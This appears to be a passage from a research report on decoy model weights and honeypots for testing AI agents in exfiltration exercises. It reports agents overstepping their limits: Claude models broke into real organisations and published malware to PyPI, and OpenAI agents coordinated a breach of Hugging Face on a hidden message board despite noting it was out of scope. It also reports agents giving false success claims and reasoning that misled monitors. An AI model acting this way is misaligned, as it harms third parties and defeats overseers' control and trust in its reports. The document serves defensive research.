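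The Horizon3.ai paper summarises a study by the company's researchers Prinos, Brush and Denton. They gave 21 models from ten providers 174 items from Honeyquest, the questionnaire about spotting weaknesses and traps. The 10,962 answers average three per model for each item.

Models fell for traps in 78.5% of cases, compared with 37% for people. When a model identified a trap in the reasoning it wrote before answering, it still attacked the trap 73.4% of the time and correctly avoided it only 20% of the time. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that a very old software version might indicate a honeypot, then marked it as worth probing.

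The 73% figure probably reflects the questionnaire more than what an agent would do on a real network. The models faced no penalty for touching a trap. They also marked real weaknesses 77.6% of the time, almost the same rate as traps, so many of them may have been marking anything that looked exploitable. hrbrmstr points out that each model answered in a single turn, from one fixed prompt, without tools or memory.

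The results also seem to conflict with Tracebit's, where a warning made agents much less successful. According to hrbrmstr, Horizon3.ai's researchers want more research into why. Tracebit's agents had a task to finish, which may partly explain the difference. In October they also had a report listing which targets to avoid, which is easier to act on than a vague suspicion.

Horizon3.ai concludes that capability doesn't protect a model from traps. Claude Opus 4.8 named traps in 98% of its reasoning and fell for 73% of them, while Llama 4 Maverick named them in only 10% and fell for 68%. But the company's chart also shows that Opus models fell for fewer traps with each version, from 92% for 4.6 to 77% for 4.7 and 73% for 4.8. Three models are thin evidence, but the trend is consistent with Tracebit's view that stronger models are harder to deceive.

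An added trap drew people's attention away from real weaknesses but did not significantly distract the models. Horizon3.ai's explanation is that an agent goes after both the trap and the real weakness. A decoy beside a real checkpoint would therefore probably work as an alarm against an agent, but it would be a poor distraction, because the agent might copy both if the network allowed it.

Horizon3.ai advises defenders to make bait obvious, since AI models took conspicuous passwords and keys 83–100% of the time. Conspicuous names make people suspicious, so a developer worried about both human and AI intruders could give the decoy checkpoint an ordinary name and plant an obvious key elsewhere.

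### Decoys that grow as the agent explores

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentSnare* that fixed decoys soon lose their influence over an agent. They tested 13 decoys on six models. On average, the decoys influenced fewer than a fifth of the agent's first 20 steps.

The proposed alternative builds the decoy while the agent explores it. If the agent tries to open a settings file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model writes one, perhaps with a fake database address and an account name. A second program checks the new file against everything the agent has already seen. It also records any changes the agent makes, so deleted files stay deleted.

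Wang and colleagues tested the system with 15 web applications that had known weaknesses, and four attacker models with up to three attempts each.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of the agents' tool calls that went to the decoy | 49.9% |
| Share of actions that stayed in the decoy after an agent first entered it | 57.2% |
| Share of the agents' reports of success that rested on decoy evidence | 89.5% |
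| Combinations of model and application in which an agent exploited the real target | 0 of 60 |

The count of zero break-ins is stronger evidence that the decoys worked if the same agents would often have broken in without them. *Optional Traps* (2026) points out that few studies of AI attackers compare a defended system with one that has the same security fixes but no deception.

The reports of success matter most for an exercise. An agent may announce that it has stolen the weights when it has something else, or nothing at all. Controllers should check the stolen file against the decoy's checksum instead of taking the agent's word. Thinkst found a similar problem with a decoy service that asks intruding agents about themselves, when one agent replied with an invented SSH key. (Thinkst says that agents set off this decoy every time in its own tests, but not how many tests it ran.)

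Nobody seems to have built a decoy for model weights that expands as an agent explores it. In principle, a program could write training logs and settings around a fake checkpoint as the agent looked for them. It could also imitate an encrypted checkpoint on demand, using a random-number generator that starts from the same secret number each time so that the agent always reads the same bytes.

Attackers can adapt too, and *Rouxii* found that agents recognise far more honeypots when their instructions explain the telltale signs.

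### Taking a real system for part of the exercise

An agent can also make the opposite error and treat something real as fake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes how Claude models broke into three real organisations during security tests. In each test, the model had to find a piece of secret text on another machine in a fictional network. The instructions said that everything was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests.

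| Model | What it broke into | What it appeared to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with the same name as the fictional target | The company was real but was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A security company whose scanner had run the model's malicious software | The internet it had reached was simulated |
| An internal research model | A company it found after scanning about 9,000 targets | The machines were simulated, until it saw evidence that they were real and stopped |

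Mythos 5 correctly reasoned early on that publishing malicious software on the real internet would be wrong. It then decided that the internet it was using was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, and uploaded the software to PyPI, the public library of Python packages. The software stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

Anthropic found these cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. When it published its account, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

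In July, Anthropic mostly accepted the models' explanation that they had thought the targets were simulated. In a later assessment, the company said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, and the copies were much more likely to judge it real. The researchers also reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged the possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

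Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the faulty set-up. The research model may have stopped by chance, because it usually carried on when researchers reran it. The assessment also added a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

### Setting limits for agents that hunt decoy weights

The same error could be much worse at an AI developer, where the real weights may be stored alongside the decoy. An agent told that its target is fake might assume that everything around it is fake too, and copy the real checkpoint as well.

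Clear instructions should help keep agents from attacking real systems. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems the model could attack, and in July the company thought a clear statement would probably have kept Claude off the internet. In reruns, Opus 4.7 was much less likely to attack when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. Controllers should therefore give the agent the decoy's exact location, tell it that everything else is real and off limits, and ask it to stop if it is unsure.

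Agents can understand a limit and still ignore it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a multi-day hack that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026) reports that one agent noted an attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. Anthropic later recreated its own incidents as a test, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

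A developer should therefore use technical means to keep agents away from the real weights. The safest place for the agents is a replica store with no connection to the real one. If the controllers use the real store, they could pass every command through a program that refuses any target not on a permitted list. They would keep the list outside the network under test, so that neither the agent nor the defenders could read it and identify the decoy. An agent could still write a script that does more than the program can detect, so the store's own permissions must also block access to the real files.

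Labels on the files are a weak safeguard. Tracebit's fake report worked because agents believed a false label, and Opus 4.7 attacked a company even though it had recognised that the company was real.

The task also has to allow for failure. Two of the Claude models in the July account started looking elsewhere after they couldn't reach the intended target. In the fourth incident, the model broke into real systems after it couldn't abort its task. Some of OpenAI's evaluations were impossible by accident, including one where staff had forgotten to upload a file. Before an exercise starts, the controllers should confirm that the decoy is in place and that the agent has a working way to give up. An agent may be unable to reach a well-defended decoy, and an honest report of that is useful to the developer.

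Monitoring should also cover what the agent does, not only its explanations. Anthropic tested a set of monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning persuaded them that the internet was simulated.

### OpenAI's advice to make agents uncertain

Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton of OpenAI discussed the Hugging Face attack at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Cox (2026), in *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach*, quotes their advice that honeytokens and deception can "introduce uncertainty into the agents' behavior". An agent that finds a password then has to consider whether the password will work or raise an alarm, which slows the agent down.

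Cox works for Tracebit. CounterCraft, another security company, quotes almost the same words, and Thinkst says deception was one of the few recommendations in the talk. Tracebit and Thinkst both gain from the advice, but the quotations are probably accurate because they agree closely. SC Media's account of the talk doesn't mention the advice.

The experiments partly support the advice. Warnings made Tracebit's agents less successful and its traps slowed them, but Horizon3.ai's models attacked despite their doubts. Much of the delay in October may also have come from extra work rather than doubt. When Tracebit gave GLM encrypted files to crack, GLM's average time to a first objective rose from 4 minutes to 31, but it still reached one in all ten runs, as it had without the trap.

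Under a tight bandwidth limit, an agent unsure which weights are real could waste days copying the wrong file. That uncertainty would matter little if the agent could quickly copy every checkpoint and sort them out later.

Cox also argues that an alert from a honeytoken would have been easier to act on, which doesn't depend on the agent's doubts. Hugging Face's defenders had to connect thousands of minor events while the agents kept trying new routes, and their automated system failed to rate the alert as serious enough to wake the on-call team. Cox lists a Tracebit decoy for each of 11 steps in the attack, but this is a vendor's after-the-fact estimate of what its products could have caught.

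### What an agent's behaviour says about a human spy

AI agents make it practical to compare decoys over many runs, which is harder with human red teams. At about $22 a run, Astra's average with all of Tracebit's traps, 20 attempts at each of two versions of a decoy would cost less than $900 in model fees. However, 20 runs of one model are closer to repeated tests of one attacker than to tests of 20 different attackers, and a new model or a different prompt could change the result.

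A developer learns more about whether a decoy would fool a human spy when an agent recognises it than when the agent doesn't. If the agent identifies the fake checkpoint from its access dates, a person with the same permissions could find the same clue. But a more patient spy might still recognise a decoy that the agent missed.

A test with an AI agent as the attacker gives better evidence that the controls would miss a human than that they would catch one. If the agent sends the decoy out and no ordinary alert sounds, a person who took the same steps at the same speed would probably have escaped notice too. If the defenders catch the agent, it may be because it tried thousands of things in an hour, while a careful person might need only a dozen commands.

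An agent's reaction to a suspected trap is the least useful result for predicting how a spy would react, because a spy has far more to lose. Horizon3.ai's models lost nothing by attacking a suspected trap, and Tracebit's agents could lose at most a two-hour run. Neither the 73% in the questionnaire nor the 2 of 40 with the fake report predicts whether a spy would touch a suspicious checkpoint.

The tests are more direct evidence about a spy agency that itself uses AI agents, if its models and instructions are similar to those tested. Such an agency would probably tell its agents about decoys, so the exercise's controllers should tell some of their agents too.

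The time limits also kept these experiments from testing whether an agent could send out a large model checkpoint without anyone noticing. Tracebit's agents needed only minutes to read a secret or gain a permission, but sending out a 2 TB checkpoint at 100 megabits a second would take 44 hours. In two hours, an agent could send less than 5% of it.
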